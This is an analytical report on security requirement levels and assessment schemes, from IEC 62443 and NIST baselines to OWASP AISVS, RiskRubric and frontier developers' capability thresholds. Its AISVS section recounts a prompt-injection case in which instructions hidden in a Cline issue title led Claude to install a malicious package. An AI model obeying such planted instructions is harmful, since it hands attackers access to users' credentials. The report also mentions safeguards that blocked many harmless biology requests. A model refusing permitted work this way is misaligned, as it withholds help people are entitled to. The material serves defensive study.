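| Resource availability | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Bold type marks the targets that the robot misses. In the hospital, it falls short on four functions. The largest gap, two levels, is in data confidentiality, because the robot records video and audio of patients but protects the recordings only against accidents. The warehouse has little confidential data, so level 1 is enough there. The robot's only gap in the warehouse is in system integrity, since tampered software could drive a heavy machine into a worker.

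The warehouse can close its gap by turning on protection that the robot already has, such as a check that rejects unsigned software. The hospital can also close three of its gaps through configuration. But the robot can't get above level 2 for data confidentiality, so the hospital needs either a different robot or a compensating measure, such as keeping patient data off the robot.

The robot's achieved levels add up to 14, so their mean is 2. The hospital's targets have a mean of 2.57 and the warehouse's have a mean of 2.14. Levels that met every target would have a mean at least as high as the targets' mean, so a buyer can tell that the robot misses at least one target at each site, but not which targets it misses or what to do about them.

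A higher mean wouldn't guarantee that a robot is suitable either. A robot that exactly matched the hospital's targets would have a mean of 2.57, above the warehouse's 2.14, but would be unsuitable for the warehouse because its availability level would be 2 instead of 3. The manufacturer could also raise the original robot's mean to 2.14 by improving either system integrity or availability by one level. Only the integrity improvement would make the robot acceptable to the warehouse, and better availability would help neither buyer. The mean allows the same compensation as RISK-MAP's single percentage for a humanoid robot.

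Suppose the warehouse raises its target for restricted data flow from 2 to 3, because criminals have started to attack logistics firms through their office networks, and keeps the other six targets the same. The robot's control network must then work without the office network. If the robot checks operators' logins against an office server, the warehouse has to set up a login service on the control side. At level 4, it would have to isolate the critical network completely, and a fleet manager on another network could no longer send commands to it. The mean of the warehouse's targets rises only from 2.14 to 2.29, and one couldn't infer from that change that the login service has to move.

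### The highest-rating rule in US federal standards

The high water mark that US federal agencies use is based on the harm a breach would do, not on the attacker. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) defines low, moderate and high impact as limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm. An agency rates each type of information in a system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, then gives the system the highest rating for each of the three. A companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 200, 2006), reduces these three ratings to one level.

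FIPS 199 uses a power plant's control system as an example. The system's sensor data need no confidentiality but have high ratings for integrity and availability, and its administrative data are rated low on all three properties. The combined ratings are therefore low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because someone could leak information about the system itself. Under FIPS 200, the whole system is high-impact, so the plant starts from stricter confidentiality controls than its own rating calls for.

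The same rule would apply the invented warehouse's highest target, 3, to every function. The warehouse would then have to raise five targets by six levels in total, including data confidentiality from 1 to 3.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defends the rule by arguing that a breach of one security objective usually affects the others eventually. For example, a thief who reads an administrator's password may then be able to alter data or shut the system down. When tailoring the controls, an agency can downgrade or drop one that supports only objectives with lower ratings, if a risk assessment supports the change and the change doesn't weaken the protection of security-relevant information. The agency must record its reasons and have responsible officials approve them. A moderate-impact system with a low availability rating, for instance, may be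 able to skip an enhancement to contingency planning that is in the moderate baseline but not in the low one.

Tailoring corrects some kinds of over-protection more easily than others. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, ten that support only confidentiality, and seven that support only integrity. An agency whose system has a low availability rating may have many to remove, while the power plant's managers would find at most ten candidates for removal.

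For national security systems, the US government uses the same catalogue of controls without the high water mark. CNSS, the committee responsible for these systems, sets out the method in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). An agency keeps all three ratings, and tables link each control to the objectives it supports. CNSS argues that this reduces the need for tailoring later. This approach gives agencies predefined baselines without reducing the three ratings to one.

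### Objections to attacker levels

IEC 62443's definitions of attackers are vague. They don't specify how much money counts as "moderate" resources, and a real attacker may not fit any one definition. A criminal group could have a large budget but only general skills. A German guideline for railway signalling, which Braband describes, addresses this with a table. The assessor scores a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and looks up the security level.

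| | Resources 2 | Resources 3 | Resources 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Know-how 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Know-how 3** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Know-how 4** | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The criminal group gets level 4 because it can use its money to buy skills. If several kinds of attacker are realistic, the assessor uses the highest level. The assessor then subtracts one level if the attacker would have to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if its effect on safety would be limited. The reduction is still one level if all three apply.

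This table lets others check how an assessor reached a level, although the scores still depend on words such as "medium" and "extended". Braband's main argument for attacker levels is that the alternative, estimating likelihood, is worse. Past incidents are a poor basis for such estimates because targeted attacks don't happen at random and the discovery of one new vulnerability can change the risk immediately.

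Assessors may also disagree about the levels. Braband doesn't report a test of this, but the CVSS studies give reason to expect it. If two assessors agreed on each of the seven functions 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would produce the same vector only 48% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because both would have the same attacker in mind for every function. A disagreement about one function changes only that function's duties, and anyone comparing the two vectors can see where it is.

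The third objection is that people reduce the vector to one number. Teaching material from LMU (2026) gives each zone a single target level. Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, a chip maker's guide, describes one target for the whole control system. These are clear examples, but there is no count of how often this happens.

Even a 2015 draft of Part 3-2, the part of the standard on risk assessment, did this. The assessor rated a threat's likelihood $L$ and impact $I$ from 1 to 5, and the draft's example formula gave the target level:

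$$\text{target} = \min\left(4,\ \left\lfloor \frac{L \times I}{4} - \frac{1}{4} \right\rfloor\right)$$

The half-brackets in the formula mean rounding down. A threat rated 4 for both likelihood and impact gets a target of 3, and one rated 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact gets a target of 1. Braband objected that the formula multiplies ordinal ratings and produces one number where the standard requires seven. Braband also objected that the draft never justified dividing by 4, which it treated as the tolerable risk. The resulting number also measures how much the risk must fall, while the rest of the standard defines levels by the type of attacker. The draft was voted down. IEC now describes Part 3-2 as requiring a detailed risk assessment for each zone and conduit.

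Braband's alternative keeps the risk matrix but doesn't do arithmetic with it. The assessor starts with level 1 for every function and checks whether each threat scenario is tolerable. If one isn't, the assessor raises the level only for the functions that would help. A problem with logins and user rights might lead to (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). A tampering problem might then lead to (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) and, if that isn't enough, to (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The assessor rechecks all the scenarios after each change, because a measure against one threat can affect the others.

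For railway signalling, Braband also describes a proposal to reduce the thousands of possible vectors to four. Five functions share one level, while data confidentiality and resource availability stay at level 1 because they have little effect on railway safety. The smaller set is much easier to use and may well be right for signals. But neither buyer of the invented robot could use it, because the hospital needs level 3 for confidentiality and the warehouse needs it for availability.

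### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers also use four levels, but each has a failure-rate target. A safety integrity level (SIL), from the general safety standard IEC 61508, limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the limits for railways. At SIL 4, the strictest level, the tolerable rate is between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 11,000 to 110,000 years. Each lower level allows ten times as many as the one above it. For functions that operate only occasionally, the limit applies to each use.

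Engineers can't convert a safety integrity level (SIL) into a security level, or the reverse. An emergency stop with a SIL of 3 will rarely fail by accident, but an attacker may still be able to disable it with a stolen password. The hospital would need both a SIL for each of its robot's safety functions and a security vector for the robot's zone.

Whether a SIL can apply to a learned component is disputed. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it can, because the SIL depends on what happens when a function fails, regardless of the technology used. They think a nursing robot that carries patients would surely need one. IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 to 4, but they think this applies to AI that corrects faults in a control system, not to AI that does the controlling.

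Braband and Schäbe propose giving the learned component part of the permitted failures. At SIL 1, a function that operates on demand may fail in at most 10% of uses. An engineer could allow 5% for the hardware and 5% for the learned component. Half of the learned component's 5% would cover dangerous misclassifications, and the other half would cover the chance that an unrepresentative sample made the error rate look too low. They work this out for a classifier with a single input that follows a known distribution. Even this requires complicated mathematics, and they leave the case of an unknown distribution to other researchers.

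An engineer could also try to rely on operating experience, but Braband and Schäbe give a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock would need about four months for SIL 1 and 34 years for SIL 4, and all of them would have to work in similar environments.

Sceptics point out that current models fall far short of these targets. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the railway limits with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and says this is why railways don't yet use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that the best image classifiers get about 1% of a standard test wrong. Even one error in 100 million images would be too many for a car that may fail only once in a billion.

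These comparisons are rough, because a wrong answer on one image isn't always a dangerous failure. A robot takes many pictures of the same obstacle and may recognise it in the next one. But successive pictures are very similar, so a model that misses a patient in an unusual posture may go on missing them. An error rate measured on familiar images doesn't reveal this. That supports the argument in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) for testing models on conditions unlike their training data.

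*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes the opposite view from the sceptics and proposes treating a learned component like a safety sensor, because the outputs of both vary with their surroundings. A technical specification for such sensors already sets failure-rate criteria for each SIL. This gives developers a clear failure rate to aim for, but showing that a component meets it remains just as hard.

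To avoid most of the problem, Braband and Schäbe suggest adding a simple conventional system that has the required SIL and blocks dangerous decisions. In the hospital, such a system could limit the force of the robot's grip regardless of the learned software's output. This approach works only if the robot has a safe action to fall back on. A wheeled cart can usually stop, but a humanoid that stops balancing while helping a patient to stand will fall.

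## Fraunhofer's catalog and OWASP AISVS: requirements for each AI application

IEC 62443 leaves requirements for the AI model inside a robot to other standards. Two documents provide such requirements for AI applications in general. Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog is a method for working out what one particular application needs, in which assessors decide how strict each requirement should be. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a fixed list of requirements, each with a level from 1 to 3, and assessors mainly decide how much of the list applies. (AISVS is separate from AIVSS, OWASP's severity score for agents.)

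### From possible damage to evidence

Poretschkin and colleagues divide trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, data protection, safety and security, fairness, transparency, and "autonomy and control", which covers how people and the AI share tasks. Security problems appear in at least three of the six, so an assessor who read only the chapter on security would miss many of them. Inputs designed to trick a model belong to reliability, tampering with the data an application runs on belongs to safety and security, and leaks belong to data protection.

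The assessment starts with a short profile of the application. The developer describes its task, inputs, outputs and surroundings, how much people supervise it, whether it keeps learning in use, and where it should not be used.

The assessor then rates the protection requirement of each dimension as low, medium or high, according to how much damage a failure could do. Damage includes injuries, violations of people's rights and indirect losses, such as harm to a company's reputation. Dimensions rated low drop out of the assessment. Reliability can't be rated low, because if an application's errors didn't matter at all, a program with random outputs could replace it and there would be little point in assessing it.

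One of the catalog's examples compares two applications that read handwriting. The first suggests how to complete a word, and the second verifies signatures on contracts. Errors are more acceptable in the first because a writer can ignore a bad suggestion, while a wrong signature check could make a forged contract look genuine. The ratings below are invented to extend the example.

| Dimension | Word suggestions | Signature checks |
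|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Low | Medium |
| Autonomy and control | Low | Medium |
| Transparency | Low | Medium |
| Reliability | Medium | High |
| Safety and security | Low | High |
| Data protection | High | High |

The assessor can skip four dimensions for the first application but has to examine all six for the second, the signature checker. The signature checker has a medium rating for fairness because it might reject people with shaky hands more often than others. Both applications need strong data protection because the first reads private notes and the second stores signatures that a thief could copy.

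The assessor goes through the risk areas of each remaining dimension. Reliability has five: errors on ordinary inputs, errors on disturbed or manipulated inputs, failure to intercept inputs the model was never meant to handle, poor estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. The assessor identifies the risks that matter for this application, sets objectives for how much risk may remain, and turns those objectives into criteria. Criteria should be numerical where possible, and someone has to justify each target. For the signature checker, one criterion might be that it accepts at most one in 1,000 skilled forgeries.

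The developer then documents the measures that meet the criteria. Poretschkin and colleagues sort measures by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the surrounding software or the application's operation. The developer of the signature checker could add skilled forgeries to the training data, tune the model to reject more doubtful cases, send those cases to a clerk, and repeat the tests as forgers improve. The checker would have to classify about 3,000 forgeries without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the invented criterion of at most one error in 1,000. The forgeries would also have to be as good as the ones criminals make.

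In the last phase, the assessor compares the evidence with the criteria and records any gaps. An application with gaps can still pass, because the assessor weighs the remaining risks in each dimension against that dimension's protection requirement. The same gap may be tolerable where the requirement is medium but not where it is high.

Finally, the assessor looks for conflicts between dimensions. For instance, if the signature checker explained every rejection, it would be more transparent to honest customers but would also show forgers what to correct. Poretschkin and colleagues accept a gap if it is within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

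This step permits some compensation between dimensions, but unlike a weighted sum, it has no fixed exchange rate, and the assessor has to record which risk the developer wants to leave in place and why. But the catalog doesn't define "reasonable limits", so the result depends partly on how well the developer argues.

The catalog covers mainly risks that AI causes or worsens, so a full assessment also needs ordinary software and hardware checks. It generally assumes one AI component per application. An assessor can examine several components separately, but the catalog has no method for assessing how they interact, and many of the dangers in a group of agents arise from those interactions.

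### Why the catalog has no universal thresholds

Poretschkin and colleagues chose not to set universal minimum scores. They wanted the catalog to work for every kind of AI application, and a threshold that suits one may be too low or too high for another.

They illustrate this with the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A universal minimum of 45 would rule out systems that are good enough for social media, while a minimum of 35 would admit some that aren't good enough for medical letters.

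Assessments are hard to compare when developers set their own criteria. Suppose two companies sell signature checkers. One company's criterion allows its product to accept one forgery in 1,000, and the other's allows one in 100. If each product just meets its own criterion, both could get a positive assessment, although the second accepts ten times as many forgeries. A developer could also run the tests first and then choose a criterion that the product is sure to meet.

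A bank can avoid this by setting the criterion itself and testing both products on the same forgeries. Industry bodies could also agree on thresholds for common uses, as the BLEU recommendations do for two kinds of translation. This would make products for the same use comparable without forcing one threshold on all applications, but somebody would have to decide which applications count as the same use.

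### AISVS: one list with three levels

OWASP gives every organisation the same list, so two systems that meet the same level of the same version have satisfied the same requirements. The current version, 1.0, has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics from training data to monitoring.

| Level | Controls | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems |
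| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries |

Organisations choose a target level from the system's risk profile, and OWASP thinks most production systems should aim for at least level 2. But AISVS doesn't include a method for assessing risk, and a system can match two levels in the last column of the table. A bank's chatbot, for example, faces customers, which suggests level 2, but banking is regulated, which suggests level 3. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard recommends level 2 as the default for production systems and level 3 where business impact, regulation or pressure from attackers justifies it, so the bank still has to decide whether level 3 is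 justified for its chatbot.

The target is also a single level for the whole system, whereas under IEC 62443 the owner sets a separate target for each security function. A company that needs level 3 only for its training data would have to meet level 3 everywhere, or depart from the scheme by setting a target for each chapter.

An appendix on AI-assisted coding sets different requirements at different levels for records of where AI-generated code came from. In the June 2026 text on a Japanese translation site, *付録 C*, level 2 requires the deployment pipeline to check whether these records exist and are intact before the code moves on. Level 3 requires that the pipeline can reject code if the required records are missing or if the code came from an untrusted environment. Read literally, the level 2 requirement would let a company discover that a record is missing and release the code anyway.

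The chapters on agents set requirements for what happens after a model produces an output. According to Beard, these include human approval for high-impact actions, a way to stop the agent, and checks for hidden instructions in what a tool returns.

*The first real standard for AI security* (2026) describes an attack that shows why these requirements matter. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an outsider could compromise the coding tool Cline by opening an issue (a public bug report) with instructions hidden in its title. The instructions caused the model Claude to install a malicious package, through which an attacker could reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Requiring human approval before the installation could have stopped this attack. Testing the model alone might have measured how often it follows such instructions, but not what an attacker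 could reach when it does.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also ties security requirements to a system's intended purpose, which largely determines whether the system is high-risk. The provider states this purpose in its instructions, documentation and sales material. High-risk purposes include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and some of these duties depend on a model's capabilities.

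The same model can therefore fall into either category, depending on its use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applicants and also drafts emails, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. A company that buys an email assistant and starts using it to rank applicants changes the assistant's purpose and takes on the duties of a provider under Article 25.

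Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also be protected against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

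The article has no numerical thresholds, so a provider has to work out what is appropriate, as a developer does with Fraunhofer's catalog. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that such laws set important expectations but don't specify how to audit robustness. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

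The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Until then, providers have no finished standard for establishing whether a system complies with the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that Fraunhofer completed its catalog before the Act's text was final. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI but has no technical specification for individual systems, so a certified company's systems don't automatically comply with the Act.

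### RiskRubric: a grade for the model

Many developers choose a model before anyone has assessed the application and want a quick way to compare models. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, launched RiskRubric for them in September 2025. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes how automated attacks and searches of public information produce a report card for each model, covering transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. For one of the security indicators, the software sends hostile prompts and keeps transcripts that show where the model ignored its restrictions.

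The six results combine into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. According to *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026), assessing only the model "leaves substantial attack surface unmeasured", because companies now connect models to tools and agents. CSA therefore announced in June 2026 that it planned to also rate agents and the servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to software. It scheduled the new platform for the third quarter of 2026.

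CSA also replaced reputation with "excessive agency", which covers whether a service stays within its permitted scope, and changed the weights.

| Pillar | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
| Reliability and privacy | 20% each | 16% each |
| Transparency and safety | 15% each | 16% each |
| Excessive agency | – | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | – |

Dropping reputation makes sense because, as Catteddu explains, it mixed up a vendor's record with the behaviour of its model. But the new weights make poor security easier to offset. If the score is a plain weighted sum, a model with 40 for security and 90 for everything else would score 80 under the new weights, up from 77.5 under the old ones. CSA plans to adjust the scoring to the type of service, which could change this.

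Several companies will run the tests, and a new confidence index will depend on how many of their scanners contributed to a score. This improves on using a single scanner, but the number of scanners doesn't show whether they agree. Even if they do, they could all miss the same attack and raise confidence in a wrong result.

Even a good test of an agent can't cover the permissions a company later gives it. The agent would get the same grade whether a shop lets it issue refunds of any size or requires a clerk's approval above €50.

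Reavis suggests a way to use the report card without relying on its overall grade. When a developer asks to put a model in a customer chatbot, the security team checks whether the model meets minimum thresholds for reliability and privacy, then adds safeguards where other results are weak. For example, if the model is vulnerable to injected instructions, the team can check inputs more strictly. The report card provides evidence about the model, which is one component of the chatbot, and the team still sets the requirements for the chatbot.

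### Making the judgements repeatable

Fraunhofer's catalog leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, so two assessors may reach different conclusions from the same documents. Two papers from October 2026 try to reduce this, one by tying ratings to files that others can inspect and the other by making each conclusion more specific.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) rates security controls from 0 to 3. Each control's definition specifies which file or record to inspect, such as a build log or a dependency list, and what it must contain for each rating. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack, so a reader can trace any result back to the files behind it. The attacks come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques against AI systems.

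The researchers proved that the rules produce a valid level for every possible set of ratings, and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier. People still have to decide which controls count against which attacks. Huang and colleagues store these decisions in a versioned policy so that another team can reuse them to repeat the assessment.

The researchers tried the method on snapshots of five open-source projects. In one experiment, they set some of the controls to the top rating and ran the rules again. In KServe, which runs AI models on servers, the number of attacks at the lowest feasibility level rose from 2 to 9, but a summary index for the whole project fell only from 198 to 184. In another project, the index fell from 324 to 266. The worst attack risk didn't change, because controls outside the experiment were still missing. The researchers also made real changes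 to copies of the projects, such as adding automatic security scans, to check that the results would change too.

The first experiment shows that the rules respond to better ratings, which is close to what the proofs already guarantee. It doesn't show that the projects would be harder to attack. The proofs also cover only the steps after an assessor has read a file and chosen a rating. Specifying the file should reduce disagreement at that earlier step, but measuring the reduction would take a test with several assessors.

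Owotogbe and colleagues start with the claim being audited. A usable robustness claim specifies the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the acceptable result. "This classifier is robust" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the last three. An auditor can check a claim that the classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when its images contain a stated amount of random noise, although passing that test doesn't show that it stays accurate in fog.

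The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim within a defined scope. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has less evidence than one who can inspect the model, its code and the developer's test results.

Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for audits of this kind. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", which is evidence that practitioners find the requirements sensible. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on outside components and suppliers. Nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

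Specific claims would restore some of the comparability lost under the catalog. A claim such as "accepts at most one in 1,000 forgeries by people who practised from three genuine signatures" can apply to any signature checker, so a bank can compare two products if both companies had to support it. The wording also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover a forger who has practised from fifty signatures.

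### Do checklists reward paperwork?

Critics of requirement lists reasonably worry that companies will get better at producing documents without improving their security. Under Fraunhofer's catalog, an application can get a positive assessment before it goes into operation. In that case, when assessing processes for handling later changes, the assessor judges mainly whether the planned process would be sufficient, not whether anyone follows it. Poretschkin and colleagues want an assessment during operation to also check whether the process is followed.

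A testable requirement can also be too easy to meet. AISVS requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can easily check this, but a company that replaces its credentials every ten years would pass, even though a stolen credential could remain usable for years.

Written security standards have also spread faster than ways to verify compliance with them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that organisations and regulators still lack practical methods for doing so. In particular, companies that use someone else's AI system can't reliably assess the provider's security.

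Beard argues that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work, and recommends penetration tests, in which specialists attack the system with the owner's permission. His employer, LRQA, sells such tests, but the argument is sound. OWASP includes only verifiable requirements in AISVS and suggests audit steps and evidence for each. Poretschkin and colleagues also say that independent tests give more assurance than the developer's own results.

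The evidence an auditor accepts matters more than whether the requirement is on a list. For the agent's credentials, the weakest evidence is a policy requiring monthly replacement. A configuration file shows that someone set up the replacement, and a log shows that it happened last month. The strongest evidence is a test in which the system rejects an expired credential. Such tests take an auditor longer than reading a policy, so it makes sense to require them first where the protection requirement is high.

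Single scores have the same problem, as RISK-MAP's use of datasheets for its three robots showed. Tests don't settle it permanently either, because developers can prepare for a familiar test and an update can make an old result worthless. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends continuing verification after deployment, using evidence from incidents and real use. After an update, an assessor needs the earlier documents to find out what changed and which tests to repeat.

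## Capability thresholds at frontier AI developers

Fraunhofer's catalog and AISVS start from an application, but the companies that train the most capable models must decide how much protection a model needs before anyone knows what customers will build with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make this decision separately for several kinds of danger. They test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and compare the results with a capability threshold, a description of what a dangerous model could do. A model that reaches the threshold must have certain safeguards, so the threshold works as a requirement level for one kind of danger.

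### Three frameworks

OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels, High and Critical, in each domain. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

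The thresholds are short descriptions, not test scores. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. It is High in self-improvement if it has the same effect, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

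Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1), new ones (CB-2), and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

### Security levels for model weights

Refusals and filters restrain only people who use a model through its developer. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can run it elsewhere and train the refusals away. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attack each should withstand.

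| Level | Attacker | Approximate means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

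Unlike IEC 62443, RAND's framework quantifies the attacker's resources. RAND's researchers thought that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate that research. OpenAI instead requires security controls that meet its own High standard. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The standard covers criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attacks.

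Level 2 seems low for a model that could help with a biological attack, because security at that level doesn't have to stop ten professionals with a million dollars. Google DeepMind points out that one company's security does much less good if the rest of the field doesn't match it. That is true when rivals have equally dangerous models, but it is a poor reason for a developer that is ahead of its rivals to settle for weaker security.

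### GPT-6 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing Astra two days later.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and write working attacks for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

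OpenAI first used a public test with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and successfully used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

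In the tests closest to the first condition, Astra attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

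Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some successes involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a judgement, because OpenAI has not published a number for "many", and its experts and Irregular apparently used different standards for "hardened". The decision still seems sound, because two complete break-ins without human ideas are close to what the first condition describes. OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound, since better tools or longer runs could reveal more capability.

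Because the level also applies during development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated its training systems more strictly, and added monitors that alert staff who can stop the work. It also paused work that didn't comply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, made a recommendation on the safeguards for release, and OpenAI's leadership then judged them sufficient.

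Customers get different amounts of Astra's cyber capability. OpenAI gave advanced access first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit under the default settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model is the same in both cases and is rated Critical, so a customer can't tell from the level alone what the product will do.

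### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The main argument compares Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. The conclusion therefore depends on the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. Checking specific weaknesses is better than comparing total scores, but a series of small improvements across models could still cross a threshold without any single step looking decisive.

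Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and that AI has not doubled the pace of its development for a sustained period. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested the model's research abilities for ten working days. Anthropic says outside testing was consistent with its conclusion, but METR did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold. After an earlier release, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic was "going on vibes" because its autonomy tests no longer separated one model from the next.

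Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as the Claude Fable models. These safeguards can change while the threshold stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need more access can apply to a verification programme.

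Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cybersecurity capabilities. It still widened its safety margin against jailbreaks for the time being, and the service sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic did this because Opus 5.5's biology and cyber capabilities are comparable to those of Mythos 5.1, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. Users may therefore face strict limits in a domain where Anthropic has not announced that the model crossed a threshold.

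### What a combined score would hide

Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. If Critical counts as 2, High as 1 and below High as 0, Astra's average is 1, or High, the same as that of a model rated High in all three domains. If OpenAI had used this average, it would have had no duty to protect Astra during development, even though protections such as the pauses and encryption were among the main consequences of the decision.

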